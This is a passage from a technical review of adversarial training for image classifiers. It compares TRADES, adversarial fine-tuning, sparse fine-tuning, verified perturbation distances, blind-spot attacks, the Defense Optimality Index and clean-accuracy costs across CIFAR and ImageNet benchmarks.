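A random start only partly prevents catastrophic overfitting. Zhao and Bagchi cite later work that found single-step training from scratch stable only at lower budgets. That work added a penalty, GradAlign, which encourages the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point to point the same way. *SORA* (2026) still treats catastrophic overfitting as the known limitation of plain FGSM training and includes the method as a baseline for that reason.

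### TRADES and its weight β

Training only on altered images gives no separate control over clean accuracy. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, splits the loss into two parts:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)).

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives to the labels. The first part is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all labels of p ln(p/q), to measure how far an attacker can move the probabilities from p to q. This second part doesn't involve the correct label, so it penalises changes in a prediction whether or not the original prediction was right.

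The weight β sets how much ordinary loss can increase in exchange for steadier predictions. On a problem with two labels, two networks can both give the correct label a probability of 0.6 after the worst change to an image, but give it different probabilities on the unaltered image.

| | Correct label, unaltered image | Ordinary loss | Divergence | Total, β = 1 | Total, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
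| Network A | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 1.46 |
| Network B | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

With β = 1, the TRADES loss is lower for network A, which is more confident on the unaltered image, but above a β of about 1.2, including at β = 6, it is lower for network B, whose prediction barely changes. The loss of Mądry and colleagues is 0.51 for both networks because it is calculated only on the altered image. At β = 0, TRADES is ordinary training. A very large β can ruin clean accuracy, because a network that gave every picture the same probabilities would have a divergence of zero.

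*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) compared the two losses on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. It used ViT-B, a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and computes how they relate to each other. TRADES gave 86.2% clean accuracy and 41.4% under AutoAttack, compared with 85.0% and 41.2% for the standard loss. This is a small gain in clean accuracy with almost no change in accuracy under AutoAttack, but the comparison covers only one network and one dataset.

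### Adversarial fine-tuning from an ordinary network

Adversarial training can start from a network that has already been through ordinary training, rather than from random weights. In *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020) continued training such a network on attacked images for only ten epochs (passes through the training set).

The "slow start, fast decay" learning rate schedule is meant to avoid overfitting. In long adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy kept rising on the training images but peaked early on the test images and then fell. Overfitting was worse when the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, stayed constant for many epochs. The schedule starts with a small learning rate so that the network adapts to attacked images without losing what it has learned about ordinary ones. The rate rises over the first few epochs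 and then falls quickly, before the network has time to overfit.

The table covers the two datasets on which the same architecture was tested before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning, and after PGD training from scratch. The attack is 20-step PGD, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 2/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Time |
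|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | Ordinary | 82% | 0% | about 750 minutes |
| | PGD from scratch | 62% | 20.5% | about 5,000 minutes |
| | Adversarial fine-tuning | 68.2% | 23.3% | 486 minutes |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | Ordinary | 76.0% | 0.1% | not given |
| | PGD from scratch | 68.0% | 45.0% | about 280 hours |
| | Adversarial fine-tuning | 69.5% | 43.0% | 32 hours |

On CIFAR-100, adversarial fine-tuning gave higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training from scratch. On ImageNet, its clean accuracy was 1.5 points higher, but its robust accuracy was 2 points lower. On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned network reached 88.2% clean and 51.7% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for the network trained from scratch, but the two networks had different architectures.

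Jeddi and colleagues describe adversarial fine-tuning as about ten times faster than adversarial training from scratch, which is true if a trained network is already available. The 486 minutes can't include the ordinary training, which alone took longer than that. Including it brings the total to about 1,240 minutes, a quarter of the time adversarial training takes from scratch. The experiment also changes both the starting weights and the length of training, so some of the improvement on CIFAR-100 may come from stopping before the network overfits.

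Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, better isolated the effect of the starting weights. They adversarially trained each network on ImageNet for 50 epochs, once from random weights and once from weights produced by ordinary training on the same images. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a stronger test, at a perturbation limit of 4/255.

| Network | Clean, random start | Clean, ordinary start | Robust, random start | Robust, ordinary start |
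|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 64.0% | 69.4% | 37.1% | 41.6% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 60.5% | 68.0% | 31.7% | 38.9% |
| ViT-S | 61.5% | 66.8% | 31.8% | 39.1% |

Three variants with a different first layer improved in the same way. The networks that started from ordinarily trained weights had more training in total, so the comparison doesn't match amounts of training, but it shows that ordinary training is a useful first stage. It also made adversarial training more stable. With strong data augmentation (random distortions and mixtures of the training images), a ConvNeXt failed to train from random weights but trained successfully from ordinarily trained ones.

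Ten epochs are probably too few to get the method's best results on ImageNet. When Singh and colleagues added strong augmentation and went from 50 to 300 epochs, the ConvNeXt-T's clean accuracy rose from 71.0% to 72.4% and its robust accuracy from 46.5% to 48.6%. They saw no further benefit from starting with a network trained on a larger dataset, but Jeddi and colleagues saw a large benefit. Their ResNet50, whose first stage used about a billion extra images, reached 74.5% clean and 50.5% robust accuracy.

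### When the task changes as well

The starting network in those experiments already knew the task, but trainers often adapt a public network to new classes. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, found that adversarial fine-tuning can fail outright in this case. They trained six ordinary networks on five new tasks for 50 epochs. With a fixed budget of 4/255, a Swin transformer stayed below 5% accuracy until about epoch 10 on Caltech256, until about epoch 25 on car models and until after epoch 30 on aircraft models. The attacks delayed learning of the new task, which left little time for training afterwards.

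The remedy is to raise the perturbation budget gradually. Training uses unaltered images for the first 12 epochs, raises the budget linearly until epoch 37, and then keeps it at the full value. The table gives clean and robust accuracy for the Swin transformer at 4/255.

| Task | Fixed budget | Gradual budget |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.7% / 4.8% | 73.8% / 32.0% |
| Cars | 60.2% / 29.7% | 84.7% / 43.2% |
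| Caltech256 | 80.0% / 57.2% | 85.4% / 56.4% |

The gradual budget gave higher clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of network and task, and higher robust accuracy in 21 of them at 4/255 and in 28 at 8/255. Jumping straight from no attack to the full budget was unstable, and accuracy often collapsed without recovering. Jeddi and colleagues made such a jump without a collapse, perhaps because their learning rate started so low.

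*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) argued that robustness on a new task requires a starting network that is itself adversarially trained. Ngnawé and colleagues showed that this claim is too strong, since starting from an ordinarily trained network can also give substantial robustness. A robust start is still better where one is available. On aircraft, a robustly trained Swin transformer reached 74.0% clean and 56.5% robust accuracy with a fixed budget. Its clean accuracy was about the same as with the gradual method, and its robust accuracy was over 24 points higher.

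Starting from robustly trained weights also seems to prevent catastrophic overfitting in single-step adversarial training at smaller perturbation sizes. Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned robustly trained transformers on five datasets and saw no catastrophic overfitting at 4/255 or 8/255, even when the attack had no random start. For the Swin transformer, single-step training gave an average robust accuracy only 0.39 points lower than PGD at 4/255 and 1.39 points lower at 8/255, in a quarter of the time. A ResNet-50 that they trained from scratch with the same attack at 8/255 ended with almost no robustness under PGD, but the models also differ in architecture, so the comparison is only suggestive. At 16/255, fine-tuning all the weights with the single-step attack did lead to catastrophic overfitting.

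### Training only a few of the weights

Wang and colleagues asked whether adversarial fine-tuning needs to change every weight. Their method, SAFT, first runs one epoch of adversarial training and adds up the size of each weight's gradient. It then selects roughly the 5% of weights with the largest totals (3.6% to 4.8% in the main experiments) and freezes all the others at their starting values. The selected weights are individual entries scattered through the network.

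The table compares SAFT with full adversarial fine-tuning at 8/255. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack, and was 0% for every network before adversarial fine-tuning.

| Network and dataset | Clean, before | Clean, all weights | Clean, SAFT | Robust, all weights | Robust, SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 85.0% | 82.6% | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 94.5% | 83.1% | 78.1% | 40.5% | 38.5% |
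| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 72.0% | 67.4% | 35.9% | 33.2% |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 86.1% | 64.1% | 62.6% | 22.6% | 21.8% |
| ViT-B, TinyImageNet | 80.9% | 58.8% | 54.4% | 14.9% | 14.3% |

SAFT keeps most of the robustness but has lower clean accuracy in every row, by 1.5 to 5 points. Its robust accuracy is higher in only one case, by less than half a point, and a different random seed could easily reverse that. SAFT compares better with LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them, which is the product of two narrow matrices. On ViT-B with CIFAR-10, LoRA reached 79.5% clean and 38.6% robust accuracy, with more trainable weights than SAFT.

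SAFT's savings are modest. On ViT-B, peak memory fell from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB, and 40 epochs took 4.84 hours instead of 4.86. SAFT still computes the full gradient before discarding most of it, and still attacks every image. The attacks take up most of the time in any such method. When Zhao and Bagchi trained only a network's final layer against PGD, it still took 12 hours, compared with 13.5 for all the weights.

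Accuracy under PGD depends heavily on which weights are selected. SAFT reached 44.4%, compared with 25.4% when Wang and colleagues selected 5% of the weights by their gradients on unaltered images, and 11.9% when they selected 5% at random. They conclude that a small set of weights is specific to robustness. However, weights with larger gradients also move further at the same learning rate, so the other selections may have done worse partly because they were trained too little. The selected set also changes during training, and only about 56% of the original weights were still in it when they repeated the selection at epoch 10.

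### Ordinary fine-tuning can lose robustness

Ordinary fine-tuning adapts a network to a new task without any attacked images, and it can make the network less robust as it goes on. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, followed this during training. They started from a ViT-Base network with ordinary training on 14 million images and adapted it to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech256, bird species and dog breeds. They used seven methods:

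- full fine-tuning, which changes every weight;
- linear probing, which trains only the final layer;
- BitFit, which changes only the constants added in each layer;
- LoRA;
- Adapter and Compacter, which insert small trainable layers;
- (IA)³, which learns multipliers for values inside the network.

The network was attacked repeatedly during training with 15 steps of PGD at a budget of 1/255. On Caltech256, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 weight updates for most methods. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% by around update 400, then fell steadily to about 10%.

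Part of the rise in robust accuracy is unavoidable, because robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, and the network can hardly classify anything at first, when its newly added weights are random. The fall is more informative, because images became easier to attack while clean accuracy was still improving or holding steady. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to the network's growing use of features that help predict the label but that an attacker can easily change.

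Robustness fell gently on CIFAR-10 as clean accuracy rose, but it dropped sharply on Caltech256, birds and dogs when clean accuracy came within about ten points of its maximum. To compare methods, Li and colleagues plotted clean against robust accuracy throughout training, kept the points that no other point beat on both, and measured the area under the resulting curve. BitFit scored highest on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Compacter on the other three datasets. Li and colleagues say that full fine-tuning and linear probing did poorly on every dataset, but by their own figures Adapter scored below both on Caltech256 and birds.

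The budget in this study was an eighth of the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. At the usual budget, the networks would have had almost no robustness to lose, as the ordinary networks in the SAFT experiments show. Stopping ordinary fine-tuning early can therefore preserve some resistance to very small changes, but only adversarial training has made these networks robust at the usual budgets.

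## How adversarial training changes the distances

Bosman and colleagues adversarially trained two of the fully connected MNIST designs they had already studied, nn and relu_4_1024, and repeated the verifier search. These designs had the lowest and highest median distances, respectively, after ordinary training. They trained one version of each with single-step attacks from a random start at a budget of 0.2, and another with PGD at a budget of 0.3. Distances are in ℓ∞ unless another norm is named.

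| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Mean critical ε | Smallest critical ε | Mean, errors counted as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nn | Ordinary | 75.7% | 0.027 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| | Single-step | 91.0% | 0.174 | 0.007 | 0.155 |
| | PGD | 80.2% | 0.268 | 0.007 | 0.206 |
| relu_4_1024 | Ordinary | 94.1% | 0.068 | 0.003 | 0.066 |
| | Single-step | 97.8% | 0.223 | 0.017 | 0.223 |
| | PGD | 78.2% | 0.290 | 0.007 | 0.223 |

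The distances come from the first 100 test images. The first mean covers only the images that each network classifies correctly, while in the last column misclassified images count as having a distance of 0. The average verification gap was at most 0.003, so these distances are nearly exact.

Adversarial training multiplied the mean distance by between three and ten. The distances grew across the whole set of images, which surprised Bosman and colleagues, who had expected the gain mainly among the most fragile ones. This finding is about the distribution, so a particular image could still have become easier to attack. A few images stayed very fragile. The PGD networks were trained against changes of 0.3, yet each has a test image with a critical ε of 0.007.

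The higher clean accuracy after single-step training is misleading because the ordinary version of nn, at 91.0%, was poorly trained. Another ordinarily trained network in the study, net_256x2, has as many layers and weights as nn and reaches 99.5%. Bosman and colleagues also used an automatic search to tune the adversarial training settings, but took the ordinary networks ready-made from earlier work.

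After adversarial training, the distances mostly no longer fit a log-normal curve. Seven of the eight distributions (one training and one test distribution for each of the four networks) failed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. One likely reason is that the long tail has moved from the right to the left. A PGD attack at 0.3 failed on about 65% of the test images that the PGD version of nn classifies correctly. If this network's distances were log-normal, fewer than half would exceed 0.3, because a log-normal distribution has a median below its mean. Training pushes distances past 0.3, but they can't go much further, because an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, which can have only one label.

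### Convolutional networks, traffic signs and CIFAR-10

Adversarially trained networks are harder to verify. For nn, the number of verifier runs that timed out rose from 3 to 209 after single-step training and to 178 after PGD training. The verification gaps stayed small for nn but were much wider for most of the other networks. Adding the average gap to the mean critical ε gives an upper bound on the mean distance, so the true mean for the images the verifier could handle lies between the two bounds in the table.

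| Dataset and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Mean distance, lower bound | Mean distance, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convMedG | Ordinary | 98.6% | 0.127 | 0.143 |
| | PGD, budget 0.1 | 99.1% | 0.133 | 0.186 |
| | PGD, budget 0.3 | 98.8% | 0.288 | 0.324 |
| Traffic signs, GTSRB_6_256 | Ordinary | 80.0% | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| | Single-step, 8/255 | 60.4% | 0.023 | 0.042 |
| Traffic signs, GTSRB_7_1024 | Ordinary | 79.4% | 0.007 | 0.017 |
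| | PGD, 8/255 | 67.3% | 0.015 | 0.044 |
| CIFAR-10, conv_big | Ordinary | 65.0% | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| | PGD, 8/255 | 59.3% | 0.010 | 0.056 |

For convMedG, training at a budget of 0.3 at least doubled the mean distance without lowering clean accuracy. (The study reports this network's accuracy as 99.8% in one table, but as 98.8% in the text and two other tables.) At a budget of 0.1 the ranges overlap, so the verifier's results don't show whether the mean increased. Attack results suggest that it did, since PGD at 0.2 failed on 40.6% of test images, compared with 10.8% for the ordinary network.

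Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy much more in the traffic-sign networks. GTSRB_6_256 lost almost 20 percentage points, while its mean distance rose from at most 0.013 to at least 0.023. For GTSRB_7_1024, the ranges for the mean distance with and without adversarial training overlap slightly. The verifier could not prove any positive distance for the two convolutional traffic-sign networks, with or without adversarial training.

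The CIFAR-10 distances are not very reliable. The verifier returned no result for about a fifth of the test images that the ordinary conv_big classified correctly, and this share rose to 47% after PGD training. Where runs finished, the PGD-trained network's upper bound is more than five times its lower bound. That lower bound is above the ordinary network's upper bound, which supports an increase in distance, but the two networks' means cover different images and the size of the increase is very uncertain. Bosman and colleagues excluded the CIFAR-10 networks from their further analysis for these reasons.

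Another CIFAR-10 network, resnet_4b, has the additional problem that its reported accuracies conflict. The main table lists its clean accuracy as 88.4% after ordinary training and 66.8% after single-step training. An appendix gives the same figures for a larger network, resnet_18, and lists resnet_4b at 74.5% and 43.9%. The appendix is probably right, because the single-step network classified only about 40 of its 100 test images correctly. The verifier returned distances for 17 of them. These distances passed the log-normal test, but with 17 images the test rejects only gaps above about 0.33, so almost any smooth distribution would pass.

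Attacks show the direction of the change more clearly, because Bosman and colleagues could run them on every test image. After PGD training, robust accuracy under a PGD attack at 8/255 rose from 0.4% to 35.7% for conv_big and from 0% to 32.4% for resnet_4b. A stronger attack would probably lower these figures.

### Which images stay fragile

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist attacks only on its training images. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested whether new images are less well protected the further they are from the training data. Raw pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two images are, so they compared the values in one of a network's last layers. For each test image, they averaged the ℓ2 distance to the five nearest training images in that layer. They then ran the Carlini–Wagner attack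 on the test images that the network classified correctly.

On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, the attack tended to succeed more often on images farther from the training data. The trend held whether the layer used to measure distance came from an ordinarily or an adversarially trained network, and on CIFAR-10 it held with 10, 100 or 1,000 neighbours. This is only a correlation. An untidy digit that looks halfway between a 4 and a 9 is probably both far from most training images and close to the decision boundary, and more training data might not make it much safer.

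Zhang and colleagues also argue that the same effect explains why adversarial training works better on some datasets than others. The attack succeeded on 6.4% of images for Fashion-MNIST, 9.7% for MNIST and 37.9% for CIFAR-10, and the datasets fall in the same order when ranked by one measure of how much their training and test sets differ. But the comparison covers only three datasets, and the attack budgets differed (0.1, 0.3 and 8/255 respectively). On their other measure, the average distance from test to training images, MNIST is slightly lower than Fashion-MNIST.

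A second experiment altered the test images themselves before the attack. Zhang and colleagues lowered the contrast of each MNIST digit and sometimes brightened it, so that a pixel value x became

0.5 + α(x − 0.5) + β.

Lowering the contrast brings digits closer together, so they also reduced the attack budget from 0.3 to 0.3α. They used the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with PGD at 0.3. The fourth column of the table, calculated from α and β, shows how bright the attacker can make a pixel that was originally black.

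| α | β | Clean accuracy | Brightest attacked background | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 98.2% | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 98.3% | 0.32 | 15.2% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 98.4% | 0.34 | 52.3% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 98.4% | 0.36 | 82.45% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 98.5% | 0.37 | 82.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 98.5% | 0.44 | 95.45% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 98.1% | 0.51 | 99.95% |

At a contrast of 0.7 with no brightening, clean accuracy hardly changes, but the network loses most of its robustness. The attack succeeds on 82.45% of the images with changes smaller than 0.21. Zhang and colleagues use the term "blind spots" for such images, which the network classifies correctly but which have short adversarial distances.

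The success rate follows the brightness of the attacked background exactly. During training, the background was black and the attacker could raise it to 0.3 at most. The network probably learned to ignore a background up to that brightness, and this protection fails soon after an attack exceeds it. The blind spots are therefore outside what the network saw in training, as Zhang and colleagues say. But their measure barely reflects this, because the altered digits were almost as close to the training images as the originals were. Closeness in a network's last layers can help predict which ordinary test images are fragile, but it doesn't guarantee that an unusual image is safe.

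### When the curves of robust networks cross

The two adversarially trained versions of relu_4_1024 have the same mean distance, 0.223, over all 100 test images, but very different robustness curves. The table gives their robust accuracy under PGD on the full test set.

| Training | No attack | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step, 0.2 | 97.8% | 64.7% | 15.4% |
| PGD, 0.3 | 78.2% | 68.0% | 63.2% |

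The two networks have the same mean distance, but the single-step network is more robust to small changes and the PGD network is far more robust to large ones. The order switches at a change size somewhere below 0.2.

Scionis and colleagues found that the robust accuracy curves of some of the 30 stronger models they tested cross as the budget grows. In ℓ2, the curves of two CIFAR-10 defences, C19 and C9, cross beyond the usual budget of 0.5. C19 was trained against ℓ∞ changes, and C9 against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together. At 0.5, C19 has 70.3% robust accuracy and C9 has 58.9%, but C9 has the higher robust accuracy at larger budgets. In ℓ∞, they saw only one pair cross beyond the usual budget, on ImageNet.

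Crossings change the defences' rankings. In ℓ2, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places, and in ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two. Some of these moves reflect small differences in robust accuracy. At the usual ℓ2 budget, six of the CIFAR-10 defences are within 3.1 points of each other, so a slight change can move one of them several places.

### The Defense Optimality Index

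Scionis and colleagues propose ranking defences by the whole curve instead of one budget. They run their largest attack ensemble on every network and keep, for each image, the longest distance that any network achieves:

d_def(x) = the maximum of d(x; f) over all networks f in the pool.

The robustness curve of these distances is the defence frontier. It describes an imaginary network that is as robust on each image as the best real one. If ε_def is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, the Defense Optimality Index (DOI) of a network f is

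DOI(f) = (area under the curve of f up to ε_def) / (area under the defence frontier up to ε_def).

A simpler form follows from the rule that the area under a robustness curve equals the mean distance. Stopping at ε_def normally counts any longer distance as ε_def. Here it changes nothing, because no network's distance for an image is longer than the frontier's, and none of the frontier's distances is longer than ε_def. Both areas are therefore complete means:

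DOI(f) = (mean of d(x; f) over all images) / (mean of d_def(x) over all images).

The denominator is the same for every network, so the frontier only sets the scale, and ranking networks by the index gives the same order as ranking them by mean distance. The index therefore has the same weakness as any mean, which an example with two networks and five images can illustrate.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Mean | DOI |
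|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 76% |
| Network B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 70% |
| Frontier | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.66 | 100% |

Network B is more robust on four of the five images and has 80% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4, compared with 20% for network A. Network A still ranks higher because of image 5. If network A's distance for that image were 3 instead of 1.5, its index would rise to 83% and network B's would fall to 48%, even though network B hadn't changed.

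The same thing happens on a smaller scale with the two real defences whose ℓ2 curves cross. C9 has an index of 60.4% and C19 has 59.5%, so C9 ranks just above C19 even though C19 keeps 11.4 points more robust accuracy at the usual budget. The index removes the need to choose a single budget, but it does so by weighting every unit of distance equally, including distances much larger than the changes most studies consider.

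Attack errors can also affect the index. Every distance is an upper bound, and the frontier takes the longest one for each image, so it tends to select distances that the attacks overestimated. An overestimate on one network can lower the scores of all the others, though it can't change the order among them.

Within each dataset and norm, the indices share a denominator, so the ratio of two indices equals the ratio of their mean distances. This is useful for comparing C10 and C11, two CIFAR-10 defences from the same earlier work that both use ResNet-18.

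| Defence | ℓ∞ index | ℓ2 index | ℓ1 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| C10, trained against ℓ∞ changes | 70.7% | 56.4% | 24.2% |
| C11, trained against ℓ2 changes | 54.5% | 82.0% | 64.1% |

C10's mean ℓ∞ distance is about 1.3 times C11's, but its mean ℓ2 distance is about a third shorter and its mean ℓ1 distance more than 60% shorter. The norm used in training can matter as much in the wider ranking of 20 defences. The defence that ranks first in ℓ∞ is 16th in ℓ2 and 14th in ℓ1, and the one that ranks first in ℓ1 is 16th in ℓ∞.

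## How much clean accuracy adversarial training costs

The measured loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training depends on which ordinary model is the reference. The reference could be the best published model, the best one available in the same year, or one with the same architecture. If it is poorly trained, like the ordinary version of the MNIST network nn, adversarial training can even appear to improve accuracy.

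Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy and leave the ordinary model out. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, filled this in for 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, published between 2018 and 2024. They fall into four tracks, each with its own dataset, norm and budget. The clean-accuracy gap of a model is

Δ = (clean accuracy of the robust model) − (clean accuracy of the reference model),

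so a robust model with 87% and a reference with 95% give a gap of −8 percentage points. The best ordinary models come from Papers with Code, a site that collects published results. The accuracies for matching architectures come from the papers that introduced them and from public model collections.

| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to best model | Mean gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
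|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30 models) |

The best ordinary models reach 99.50% on CIFAR-10, 96.08% on CIFAR-100 and 91.00% on ImageNet.

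### Why the matched gap is the better estimate

The best ordinary model usually differs from a robust one in much more than adversarial training. On ImageNet, the best ordinary model is CoCa, which was trained on billions of labelled and captioned images, whereas 29 of the 30 robust models used no images beyond ImageNet. The gap of −17.88 points therefore includes the benefit of CoCa's data, size and design. Comparing models with the same architecture removes some of this benefit and shrinks the gap by more than half.

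Bunzel also tried to exclude ordinary models that used extra data, using a label from Papers with Code. The label doesn't work well, because the best ImageNet accuracy listed as "without extra data" is still the 91.00% of CoCa, which did use extra data. The median ordinary model isn't a good reference either, because the ImageNet list includes models that saw only one or a few examples per class, with accuracies as low as 38.1%, and the CIFAR lists have only 20 to 22 entries.

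Matching by year hardly changes the averages. The gap becomes −11.92 points on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞ and −17.76 on ImageNet, because the best ordinary models were already available when most of the robust ones came out. Year by year, the figures look like this:

| Year | CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, robust mean | Best ordinary | Gap | ImageNet, robust mean | Best ordinary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 93.57% | −6.4 | – | 80.62% | – |
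| 2019 | 86.99% | 99.37% | −12.4 | 62.56% | 87.54% | −25.0 |
| 2020 | 84.56% | 99.50% | −14.9 | 60.25% | 90.20% | −30.0 |
| 2021 | 88.39% | 99.50% | −11.1 | – | 90.20% | – |
| 2022 | 87.50% | 99.50% | −12.0 | 72.64% | 91.00% | −18.4 |
| 2023 | 93.16% | 99.50% | −6.3 | 75.88% | 91.00% | −15.1 |
| 2024 | 91.42% | 99.50% | −8.1 | 77.35% | 91.00% | −13.7 |

On ImageNet the gap has more than halved since 2020. The trend on CIFAR-10 is less clear, and the gap for 2018 looks small only because the reference accuracy is too low. Papers with Code has removed many old entries, and the best model it still lists for 2018 has 93.57% accuracy. But Bunzel's matched references include a WideResNet-28-10 that reached 96.0% in a 2016 paper. (WideResNets are convolutional networks with unusually wide layers, and the two numbers give the depth and width.) With that reference, the 2018 gap is at least 8.9 points.

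### How good the matches are

Of the 184 models with a matched reference, 94 have only a proxy, which is a related architecture with a published accuracy under ordinary training. All 94 are in the CIFAR tracks. For example, many of the strongest CIFAR-10 models use WideResNet-70-16, and Bunzel compares them with an ordinarily trained WideResNet-40-8 at 95.34%. That is probably too low for the much larger 70-16, since the WideResNet-28-10 reaches 96.0%. In the ℓ2 track, the most robust model has 95.51% clean accuracy and appears to beat ordinary training by 0.17 points. I put no weight on that result because every exact match in that track has a negative gap.

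The CIFAR-100 proxies have a bigger problem, because they seem to include an accuracy measured on CIFAR-10. The most robust CIFAR-100 model, also a WideResNet-70-16, has 75.13% clean accuracy and a listed gap of −20.21 points, which implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%. That is exactly the WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, only 5.6 points above the robust model. The mean gap of −17.47 points is therefore probably too large. The exact matches give a mean of −13.96 points, but from only ten models.

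Differences in training can instead make the cost look too small. For ImageNet, Bunzel uses ordinary accuracies from the original training recipes where newer ones exist, while robust models often benefit from newer methods. Three of four robust models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) trained for 300 epochs with strong augmentation, while the fourth, a ResNet-101, had a shorter and simpler schedule. About a quarter of the robust models in the two CIFAR ℓ∞ tracks also used extra data. An ordinary network with the same advantages would probably be more accurate than the listed reference, so the true cost is probably larger.

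Bunzel counts all 30 ImageNet matches as direct, but some are not exact because they pair a network that has a modified first layer with the standard version. Some figure captions also contradict the tables. One caption puts every robust CIFAR-10 model at or below 64% clean accuracy, although their mean in the tables is 87.49%. Another gives an ImageNet reference of 93.58%, higher than the best model in the tables. This section uses the numbers from the tables.

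A cleaner test is to train the same network with ordinary and adversarial training. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) did this on ImageNet with three sizes of XCiT, a type of vision transformer. Ordinary training gave 80.36%, 81.71% and 82.65% clean accuracy, and they estimated that adversarial training lowered it by about ten points. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' network lost 7.9 points. Both results are close to the matched averages for those datasets, which makes the averages more believable than they would be based on weak proxies alone.

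The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the perturbation budget. *VanillaBench* covers only the customary budgets, and its smallest gap is in the ℓ2 track. *RobustART* (2021) found that adversarial training on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255, an eighth of the usual size, raised the clean accuracy of transformers but lowered that of convolutional networks.

### The strongest robust models

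*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) presents the most robust model in each *VanillaBench* track. Its method suppresses small variations of an adversarially trained network's internal values around their mean. The table compares these models with newer or larger ones that *VanillaBench* doesn't include. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, and the gap is relative to the best ordinary model.

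| Track | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% | −5.9 |
| | ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% | −3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51% | 87.28% | −4.0 |
| | ViT-L/2 | 97.00% | 86.06% | −2.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% | −21.0 |
| | ViT-L/2 | 82.45% | 44.07% | −13.6 |
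| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | MeanSparse, Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% | −12.2 |
| | AdvXL, ViT-g/14 | 83.9% | 71.0% | −7.1 |

The ViT-L/2 models are vision transformers that Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained mostly on artificially generated images for *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They have slightly lower robust accuracy than the MeanSparse models but higher clean accuracy, by more than seven points on CIFAR-100. The small differences in robust accuracy may not mean much, because Amini and colleagues acknowledge that MeanSparse masks gradients to some extent and that attacks designed for it lower its robust accuracy slightly. RobustBench invites such attacks because a defence can become too closely adapted to AutoAttack.

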